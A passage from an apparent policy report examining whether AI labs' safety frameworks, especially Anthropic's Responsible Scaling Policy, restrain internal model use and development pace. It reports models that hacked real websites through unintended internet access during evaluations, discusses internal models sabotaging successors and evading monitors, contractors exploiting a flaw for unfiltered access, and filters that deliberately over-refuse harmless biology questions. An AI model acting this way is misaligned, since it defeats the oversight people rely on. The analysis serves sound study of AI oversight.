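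Some goals do concern results, including one in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* for finding ways around the company's own filters. Anthropic wanted an internal method by January 1, 2027 that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It had "moderate confidence" of success and finished in October, almost three months early. If it had failed, it would have had to discuss the failure in its next risk report, but training would have continued. Missing a goal that bears directly on pace would have the same consequences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap includes a policy framework on the speed of AI development, to supplement measures against the deployment of dangerous models.

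Few of the firm commitments in version 3.4 concern training, and most of those are procedural. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions about development. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report, and either could in principle refuse. But the reports are published on a schedule and cover models already in use, so Anthropic can start a training run between reports without first publishing a case that the run is safe.

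Anthropic has also promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including the security controls. If these protections lapsed, the company would be breaking this promise, but no clause would require it to stop training.

Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request one. The reviewers comment on the reasoning and may publish their disagreement, but they cannot delay a training run. The Future of Life Institute has complained that the frameworks lack truly independent audits. This complaint is especially relevant here because Anthropic now decides whether to train by judging overall risks and benefits, which is harder to check than whether a security standard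 has been met.

In April 2026 Anthropic responded to readers who had found the new text unclear by adding a sentence in version 3.1, which said the company could pause development or deployment even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification of something already true of version 3.0. It would also have been true without a policy, since any company is free to stop training. The promise to "strongly consider" a pause states an intent, but a company can keep it by considering a pause and rejecting it.

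Anthropic has used the freedom at least once, when it delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026. Amodei has written in his own name that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the policy contains no such clause.

### Whether Anthropic dropped the pledge as it was about to matter

The main criticism of the rewrite is that Anthropic gave up its pledge just when it might have had to keep it. The company's own documents support much of this.

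Anthropic's review of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no training pause. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it called reasonable cost and carried on. Meeting the next standard, ASL-4, would have been much harder. Under version 2.2, a model that could substantially help a state program develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was expected to need ASL-4 protection. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic had promised to describe the required safeguards before it trained any model that reached either threshold, but it never finished doing so. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, it said that even the lower of its two thresholds for automated research was becoming harder to rule out.

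Anthropic doesn't dispute the timing. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and presented this as being candid about promises it might not be able to keep. Changing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly or redefining it so that it no longer applies. But Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty in 2023, when it warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs and promised to pause whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply. That promise was meant for cases like this one, where one company can't build the safeguards in time.

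The evidence that compliance was impossible is also weaker than it first appears. The RAND finding that Anthropic cites concerns SL5, RAND's highest security level. But according to the table in the new policy, Anthropic thinks a model capable of automating AI research is likely to need roughly SL4, one level lower. SL4 may still be too hard for one company to reach quickly. If so, the old policy would have caused a long pause, which is a different objection from saying that compliance was impossible.

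Anthropic's better argument is that a long pause by one developer might make the world less safe, but the old policy already provided for this. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. The company could have kept the pledge and used the footnote if a rival did this. Instead it removed the pledge while saying that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

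## Conditions on using new models inside the company

The published policies mostly let a company's managers decide whether staff may use a newly trained model for real work. Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use, but only for a model that reaches its threshold for automating machine-learning research. OpenAI calls for safeguards on unreleased models at its Critical threshold. Anthropic's policy names no test that a model must pass before staff may use it, and relies mainly on reports that the company publishes afterward.

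The effect of these conditions on the pace of development depends on when they apply. A review required before use can keep researchers on an older model until the review ends. Safeguards during use, such as monitoring and access limits, take some computing power and staff time but let the work continue. Disclosure afterward delays nothing directly, although a company that expects to defend a decision in public may take more care over it.

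### What a model must pass before staff use it

Google DeepMind's condition comes closest of any in these policies to restricting internal use, but it has two limits. The company can give a model below the research threshold to its whole staff without this review, even if the model already writes much of their code. It can also give a model that reaches the threshold to a small team before the review. Some exception for small-scale use is hard to avoid, because somebody has to use a model to find out what it can do. But a few researchers who each run many copies of a model could do a lot of work on its successor. If "large-scale" refers to the number of people, the review might come after much of that work.

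In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published OpenAI's answer when asked how much safety testing it required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI cited its clause on Critical models and named no requirement for less capable ones. It added that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Nine months later, when Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI had not finished that update.

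A model can do real damage without reaching the Critical level. OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical before Astra, so the clause did not apply to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic at first applied one standard to staff and customers, but it set separate standards in October 2024. It still required intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, for general access. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it instead asked for access controls combined with monitoring. Anthropic explained that safety testers may need a model with some safeguards adjusted, and that vetting the people involved can make up for this. The change also allowed staff to use a model before anyone had tried to break its filters.

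Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no separate standard for internal use. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, which could include a decision to give staff a new model. But Anthropic doesn't list which decisions are relevant, or which test results should lead the officer to refuse.

Conditions on internal use matter most for sabotage by the models themselves. Anthropic writes in its policy that, in the near term, this danger mainly concerns AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not do this. In its own risk reports, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies,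 its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the recommendation, but does not guarantee this.

The recommendations become stricter for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model will probably need an internal usage policy and controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing it. The company's own plan at this threshold includes centralizing records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. These measures would make misuse easier to detect without making staff wait for a new model.

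In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for some staff as an experiment, but it is not part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What companies reported doing

A company's practice can be stricter than its policy. The Future of Life Institute comparison covered OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). It used the companies' own answers to multiple-choice questions.

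The answers differed widely. One company said outside experts had tested its model before broad internal deployment, and another said they had done so after. A third had finished only some of the outside tests beforehand, those on hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. Another said it required the same effort for internal use as for release, which is the most reassuring answer only if the company's release process is strong.

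The institute also asked about safeguards during internal use. Companies reported restricting access to "helpful-only" models, versions trained to assist without refusing harmful requests. They also reported applying misuse protections while a model runs and keeping records of everything staff enter and receive for at least 30 days. One company replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. No company selected either of the two most demanding options, which were analyzing all internal interactions for abnormal activity and monitoring them live with automatic correction of suspicious outputs.

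These answers are self-reported and more than a year old, and at least Anthropic has since described extensive monitoring of internal use. Still, the answers show that in late 2025 leading developers did not agree on whether internal use needed a formal process.

### What Anthropic must disclose afterward

Anthropic's most specific promises about internal models concern what it publishes. A risk report must cover all the company's publicly deployed models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

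The policy defines neither "large-scale" nor "fully autonomous". If an engineer assigns the tasks and checks the results, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the research isn't fully autonomous, however much of it the model does.

Risk reports come out only every three to six months, so version 3.0 said Anthropic would also publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that it had an internal model that a risk report must cover. The discussion would explain how that model changed its analysis. Anthropic reworded this rule in version 3.3, in May 2026, and described the change as refining its approach to updates between reports.

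| The 30-day rule | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic compares the internal model with | Its public models | All models whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public |
| Dangers that count | Every danger with a capability threshold, including chemical and biological weapons | High-stakes misalignment and automated research |
| Use for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Enough to require an update | Not enough unless the risks are also significantly greater |
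| The 30 days start when | Anthropic determines that the model qualifies | Anthropic determines that the model qualifies |

The new comparison means Anthropic doesn't have to repeat its analysis for a model much like one it has already discussed. It also limits how much risk can increase through a series of small improvements. If Anthropic has analyzed only the first of five internal models, it must compare the fifth with the first, even if each model was only slightly riskier than the one before.

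The shorter list of dangers loosens the policy. Version 3.4 would not require Anthropic to publish an update on an internal model that was much better than its predecessors at helping to design biological weapons but no better at research or sabotage. Version 3.0 would have required one within 30 days.

Another change allows longer delays by letting a risk report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If staff started large-scale autonomous research with a new model the day after that cutoff, and Anthropic judged that the model's risks didn't significantly exceed those it had already analyzed, the 30-day rule would not apply. The model might then first appear in a risk report about seven months later.

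That report would have to explain how Anthropic decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looked reasonable. By then the model might have helped train its successor. Both versions of the 30-day rule have a similar weakness, because they set no deadline for Anthropic to determine whether a model qualifies. Even when the rule works as intended, staff can keep using the model while the company writes the update.

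### Model 2

Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, disclosed in August 2026, is a test case for how much these provisions restrain internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff were using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

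Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported a lead of roughly 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi equated this lead with about a month of progress. He guessed that this estimate was too low, partly because Model 2 had gained much more on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

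Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This makes it harder to apply a disclosure rule that depends on whether a new model's risks "significantly exceed" those of older ones. If the tests can't measure the difference, the company has to rely on judgment about a model that its staff find useful.

The August report's assessment of misalignment includes a section on the review that Anthropic carries out before deploying a model internally. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't mention this review, so it sets no standard that a model must meet in the review and doesn't forbid staff to use a model that does badly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment plans that follow from a risk report. They could withhold a model because of what reviewers found,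 but the policy doesn't require them to.

Anthropic has promised to keep to the safeguards it describes in a risk report, or else to track and report noteworthy changes. If the review counts as one of those safeguards, Anthropic cannot quietly drop it. The company could still run the review and then approve a model over its reviewers' objections.

Anthropic's handling of Model 2 also suggests that the company requires less testing for internal use than for release. The Next Web noted that staff were already using the model heavily even though it had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before deployment. If Anthropic had required the full set first, its researchers would probably have had to wait longer to use the model.

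One reason for a lighter process is that tests of how strangers might misuse a model are less urgent while only employees can reach it. Zvi, who is skeptical of much of the report, also thinks that pilot use inside a company is a valuable way to look for misalignment if the company monitors it properly. But even during a pilot, the work that staff gave Model 2 could affect later models. A flaw in code it wrote may be easy to find and remove, but a subtle bias in data it generated might persist in every model trained on that data.

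Much therefore depends on the safeguards during use. The August report describes automated monitors that read records of internal use later and measures that block some actions in advance. For threats from internal use that people could still reverse, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm was "likely to be mitigated". As Zvi reconstructs the argument, a model would have to think about sabotage so much to succeed even once that monitors would catch it at some point.

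Zvi doubts that monitors could tell dangerous misalignment from the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice models' unintended internet access during one evaluation until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. The models had this access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. This happened in testing rather than in ordinary staff use, but it weakens the assumption that Anthropic would quickly notice a model misbehaving inside the company. The report also disclosed a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents having access to sensitive resources.

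In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The policy does not require any action when the estimate changes in this way. Staff did not have to stop using Model 2, and Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

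Outside scrutiny came later still. The report described Anthropic's models as of July 15 and appeared on August 14. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an external review, had not asked for one. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20, 97 days after the date that the report covered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

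The reviewer with the widest access, wider than METR's, was an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment. Anthropic let it search internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, it called the section candid and largely faithful. It also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident especially informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, which was unusually open.

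Model 2 supports part of the friction-only argument. Conditions on release could not restrain it, because Anthropic had no plans to release it, and it could still contribute to the company's research. Model 2 is weaker evidence about what happens when a policy delays a release, because Anthropic has not said that it kept the model inside because a safeguard was unfinished. Zvi speculates that the model might be too specialized to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

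### Contractors without the misuse filters

A safeguard may also miss some people who use a model before release or through channels customers don't see. The same risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. On these platforms, people talk with models and judge their answers, and developers commonly use the results to train models further.

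The Next Web reported, citing Anthropic's figures, that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate prepared answers.

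The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the process that would have recorded suspicious exchanges and sent them for review. Anthropic had treated a channel open to tens of thousands of outsiders as if it were internal.

This arrangement appears to have fallen short of Anthropic's own rules. Since 2024 the company had allowed lighter filtering for internal and trusted users, but only with access controls and monitoring. Here the vendors' screening was often inadequate, and the monitoring of harmful content was off. The contractors also don't fit neatly into either stage of deployment, because they were neither customers nor employees whom Anthropic had vetted itself.

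When it found the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to seek harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful use.

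Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, but the search relied heavily on Sonnet 5's judgment, and the staff who checked its results would not have seen any harmful conversation it missed.

The gap matters more as evidence of how well Anthropic knows its own safeguards, because a report on internal use can cover only the failures that the company has found. The filters were off when Anthropic rated the danger from its models as very low in its first risk report, in February 2026. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised the rating from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

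Anthropic required such filters before it would offer the models to the general public, but contractors on these platforms produced feedback without them for eleven months, and their absence did not delay the work. This shows that a condition on release can apply to customers while an important part of model development continues without it. The omission was a mistake, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic deliberately exempted development from its safeguards.

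Anthropic disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems and were using models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos not yet available to the public, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors obtained no model weights or customer data.

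## Conditions on public release, and what they cost

Conditions on public release have delayed some frontier models and limited what customers could do with others, but they have rarely kept a model from the staff of the company that made it. This is consistent with the friction-only view. It is harder to say whether the conditions also affected research, because releases bring in money and data, and building safeguards takes people who could be building models.

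### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether it would need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed well below the policy's weapons threshold, but it had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. After that launch, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not the model required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted the safeguards working before they became mandatory, and it expected that they would need improvement with practice.

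Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though the results didn't prove that it had. Anthropic was still studying the question when it released the model with the safeguards on May 22, 2025, and said it might remove them if they turned out to be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less and did not get the safeguards.

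At first, the filters covered only biological weapons. They targeted long exchanges rather than single facts because making such a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker would have to keep coming back for help.

Anthropic mentioned no delay to the launch. The filters didn't delay work inside the company either, since the policy then required only access controls and monitoring for internal use. The security measures did affect researchers. Anyone who needed the model's weights had to use a physical key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Some code changes needed extra reviews, and Claude helped with the routine ones. Anthropic wrote that these rules improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity".

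### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI added automated monitoring and asked people who wanted to use the model's more advanced abilities for security work to go through a vetting program. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately in OpenAI's own coding tools, but developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait until OpenAI judged that it could offer this safely.

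OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, according to the launch announcement. The High rating therefore restricted some customers' access to a model that had already contributed to OpenAI's research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided that a general release would help attackers too much. Instead, it gave the model to a small number of partners who defend computer systems or supply critical software, in an April 2026 program called Project Glasswing. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that the model had by then been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks.

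Staff across Anthropic had to wait 24 hours for an early version of the model while the company held an alignment review. Early signs from training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic wanted to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had arranged such a review before widespread internal use, and the model passed.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, in areas including research, model training, security and deployment safeguards. Some of this use involved little human interaction. So while the public had no access to the model, it was helping Anthropic develop later models and build the kind of safeguards that a public release would need.

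Anthropic restricted the model because of hacking, and wrote in a footnote to its system card, the document that reports the model's tests and risks, that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The risks that the card assesses under the policy are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

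So one of the strictest limits Anthropic has put on a release came from a judgment made outside its policy. A critic could fairly say that the policy's thresholds didn't cover the danger that mattered most at the time. A defender could answer that the habit of testing models for catastrophic risks helped the company notice that danger anyway. That may be true, but it is a claim about the company's culture, and it doesn't show that any clause in the policy restricted the release.

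Anthropic later offered abilities of this level to everyone in Claude Fable 5. It said in the announcement that it had spent the previous few months strengthening the safeguards and that they were now good enough. It had deliberately made them stricter than ideal. At launch, almost all biology questions were sent to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but this broad restriction let it release the model for other uses without first building a filter that could tell dangerous biology from the harmless kind.

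### The 2026 pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. It did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and the quoted passage gives no date for that.

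Some reports confused this release pause with the pretraining delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson applied the six weeks to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but they concern the training of the next one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the release pause as applying to new models in general, which is closer to what Amodei wrote.

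Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. Anthropic used the time to strengthen monitoring and controls, which address what a model might do while working for staff. A filter that blocks outside users' questions about pathogens would do little about that risk. Amodei didn't say in that passage how long the limit lasted, or whether the model was one of those whose launch Anthropic had delayed.

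It is also unclear how much of the release pause was due to the policy. Amodei attributed the pause to "our approach" and did not cite a clause. Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Holding more capable models to a higher standard appears to be the company's own judgment.

### What misuse filters cost

Misuse filters use computing power and annoy some customers by blocking harmless requests. According to figures Anthropic has published for two versions of its filters, the second used much less computing power and blocked far fewer harmless requests than the first.

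| | First version, January 2025 | Second version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power to run the model | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Source of the refusal figure | 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | One month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The older figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a research paper published four months before Anthropic put filters of this type on Opus 4. The newer ones come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At the new rate, the filter wrongly refuses about one harmless request in 2,000.

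Most of the saving in computing comes from checking requests in two stages. The model produces internal signals as it works on an answer, and these normally go unused. A program that needs very little computing power reads them for every request and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Because the first program doesn't refuse anything itself, Anthropic can make it oversensitive without bothering customers.

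The new system was also harder to bypass. In 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak (a method that gets around the safeguards on many different questions).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new version, reports that the new filter uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the old one. The old filter added 23.7 percent to the model's computation, so the new one adds about 0.8 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 1 percent.

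An overhead of this size hardly affects research. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers use 19 percent of a lab's computing power. A filter that adds 1 percent to the computing power needed to serve them would take about 0.2 percent of the lab's total. The first version would have taken about 4.5 percent, which researchers would notice if it came out of their share.

These low figures depend on a filter that blocks only a narrow range of requests. Anthropic has the filter block a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests, which fall between the clearly dangerous and the clearly harmless, to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. It widened this margin for Fable 5, so the refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 is a poor guide to Fable 5's.

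Independent tests give some idea of the difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, dropping it from second place to 94th. Biology and chemistry make up much of that test, so it greatly overstates the loss to an ordinary user. On a more representative test of longer practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent where the safeguards diverted answers to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over all the tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of them.

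Customers bear nearly all of this burden. A company can let its own researchers use a model without the filters, so a biology question that Fable 5 refuses for the public doesn't have to slow anyone inside Anthropic.

### How long models waited before the policies

Companies delayed releasing trained models before they had responsible scaling policies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first such policy. OpenAI spent the intervening months testing the model, changing its behavior and preparing a product. Every company has to do some of this work, whatever its policy requires.

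| Model | Wait | How the wait is measured | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months | From the announcement in February 2019 to full release | None |
| First version of Claude | About 6 months | Anthropic's own account of how long it held the model back | None |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | From the end of training to release | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | More than 4 months | From first staff use, with no public release by then | Yes, but it did not require the wait |

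These waits start from different events, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. But the two companies had already held models back for six months or more without any policy, so a long wait in 2026 isn't evidence that a policy caused it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a company at first kept from the public altogether. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, because it didn't know what effects the model would have, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it had watched the model break into widely used software.

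A policy can be responsible only for the part of a wait that goes beyond ordinary preparation. For Opus 4, that part may have been zero. The November 2026 pause is better evidence of delay than any of the waits in the table, because Amodei said it had pushed back planned launches. But this evidence does not show how long the delay is, or that the policy required it.

### Whether research carries on as before

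The friction-only argument holds only if delaying a release doesn't affect research. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.3-Codex support this with respect to use of the model, and so does Model 2, which Anthropic never meant to sell. But a lab's research also depends on its staff, income, data and computing power, and a delayed release can affect all of these.

The best evidence that release conditions also slow development inside the lab is Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people from building models to alignment and other work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this group includes several senior leaders, and that dozens of technical employees had already moved in recent months, with no date for their return. Amodei announced the transfers together with both the pretraining delay and the release pause, so it isn't clear how many were made because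 the misuse filters were unfinished. But a company with launches waiting for a filter has an obvious reason to put more people on it.

A company that sells less has less to spend on chips and researchers, so lost revenue should slow research. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly accepts this claim. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than it seemed.

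Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares had begun trading earlier that month, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delays cost Anthropic little, because rumors that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption spread over the same weekend, and investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how powerful the next models would be. Even a serious loss of revenue would take time to affect research, because large orders of computing power take a long time to fill. A bad quarter would mostly affect training runs a year or more away.

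A developer that withholds a model can't use customers' conversations with it to find where it fails, or train on some of them. This should also slow progress, but evidence is lacking on how much. The effect is probably modest, because customers keep using the older models, while staff, partners and paid contractors can try the new one. The loss may matter more for safeguards, because a company that withholds a model until its filters are better also gives up some of the testing that would improve them. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways around its filters, but Anthropic ran it on models already on sale rather than on Mythos Preview because so few people had access to Mythos Preview.

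Delaying a public release could speed up research by freeing computing power. A model that only staff and a few partners use needs fewer chips than one with millions of customers, and the company can give the spare chips to researchers. If a delay freed a quarter of the computing power that serves customers in Larsen and Dean's example, capability research's share of the lab's total would rise from 64 percent to almost 69 percent, giving it about 7 percent more computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, that would make research about 3 percent faster. The quarter is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero because customers who can't have the new model keep using the old one. Anthropic has also been moving staff toward safety work, so it might not give the spare chips to capability research.

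A delayed release may hurt rivals more than the company that delays it. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation, and they can study what it does well. Lifland and colleagues' argument about weaker American models and Chinese developers should also apply to a capable model that stays inside the company, since nobody outside can collect its answers. Competitors can still learn from a published system card what is now possible. But if distillation matters as much as Lifland and colleagues suppose, a delayed release could slow the companies behind the leader even if the leader's own research doesn't slow.

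### Safeguards as a condition of launch

Anthropic's main argument for its release conditions is that they made it build better safeguards. It calls the policy a forcing function because, if a launch can't go ahead without a safeguard, everyone who wants the launch also wants the safeguard finished. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that this part of the plan had worked, citing the filters it developed for the ASL-3 standard.

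The dates and the staffing figures are both consistent with the claim. Anthropic published its research on the filters before any of its models needed them, decided after 3.7 Sonnet to have them ready for its next top model, and launched Opus 4 with them in place. It then reduced their cost to a small fraction of the original. When Opus 4 launched, 5.2 percent of employees worked on security, just above the low end of the range that the ASL-3 standard anticipated. A figure so close to the low end suggests that the standard may have influenced hiring, though Anthropic might have hired the same people anyway.

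Other developers plan in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, notes that some safeguards take much more time and resources than others, so some organizations use risk forecasts to decide when to start work on them. Such planning would explain the smooth launch of Opus 4, but so would a policy with light requirements.

The evidence can't show whether Anthropic would have built the filters without the policy. It had other reasons to build them, since a company that sells to businesses and governments doesn't want its model to help with a biological attack. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted similar filters, but they may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same danger. Mythos makes the question harder, because Anthropic spent months improving safeguards so that it could release abilities of that level, although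 by its own account the policy had not required it to withhold the model. Its wish to sell the model, along with its own view of what was safe enough, seems to have driven that work.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to legislation. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers rules that block training and deployment until the right safeguards exist, because these give companies an incentive to make the technology safer. A condition that covers only release gives them that incentive only for the safeguards required for release. Anthropic had no such incentive to add the biological filters missing from its contractor platforms, since no launch depended on them.

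## What the law adds to the companies' own policies

California now requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Neither state sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training or using a model. The laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own gates, but they add few new ones. The most direct official interference with internal use came from export controls, which the US government used in June 2026 to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models.

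### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must "write, implement, and comply with" a safety framework, according to a California Legislature analysis, and must publish it. Companies that broke their own frameworks previously risked mainly embarrassment, but the state can now fine them.

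Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue face lighter reporting rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company above that threshold, one maximum penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Stopping a large training run for several weeks would probably cost far more, so the penalty alone gives a company little reason to stop.

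The duty to comply also covers only the framework that a company publishes under the law. That framework need not contain every promise in the company's responsible scaling policy, and the company can change it. SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training. Even if the pledge had been part of Anthropic's legal framework, the law would have let the company withdraw it as long as it published the change within 30 days.

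SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost identical provisions on internal use, as Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, show in a section-by-section comparison. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer owes the public a transparency report only when it releases a model. But they deal with internal use separately:

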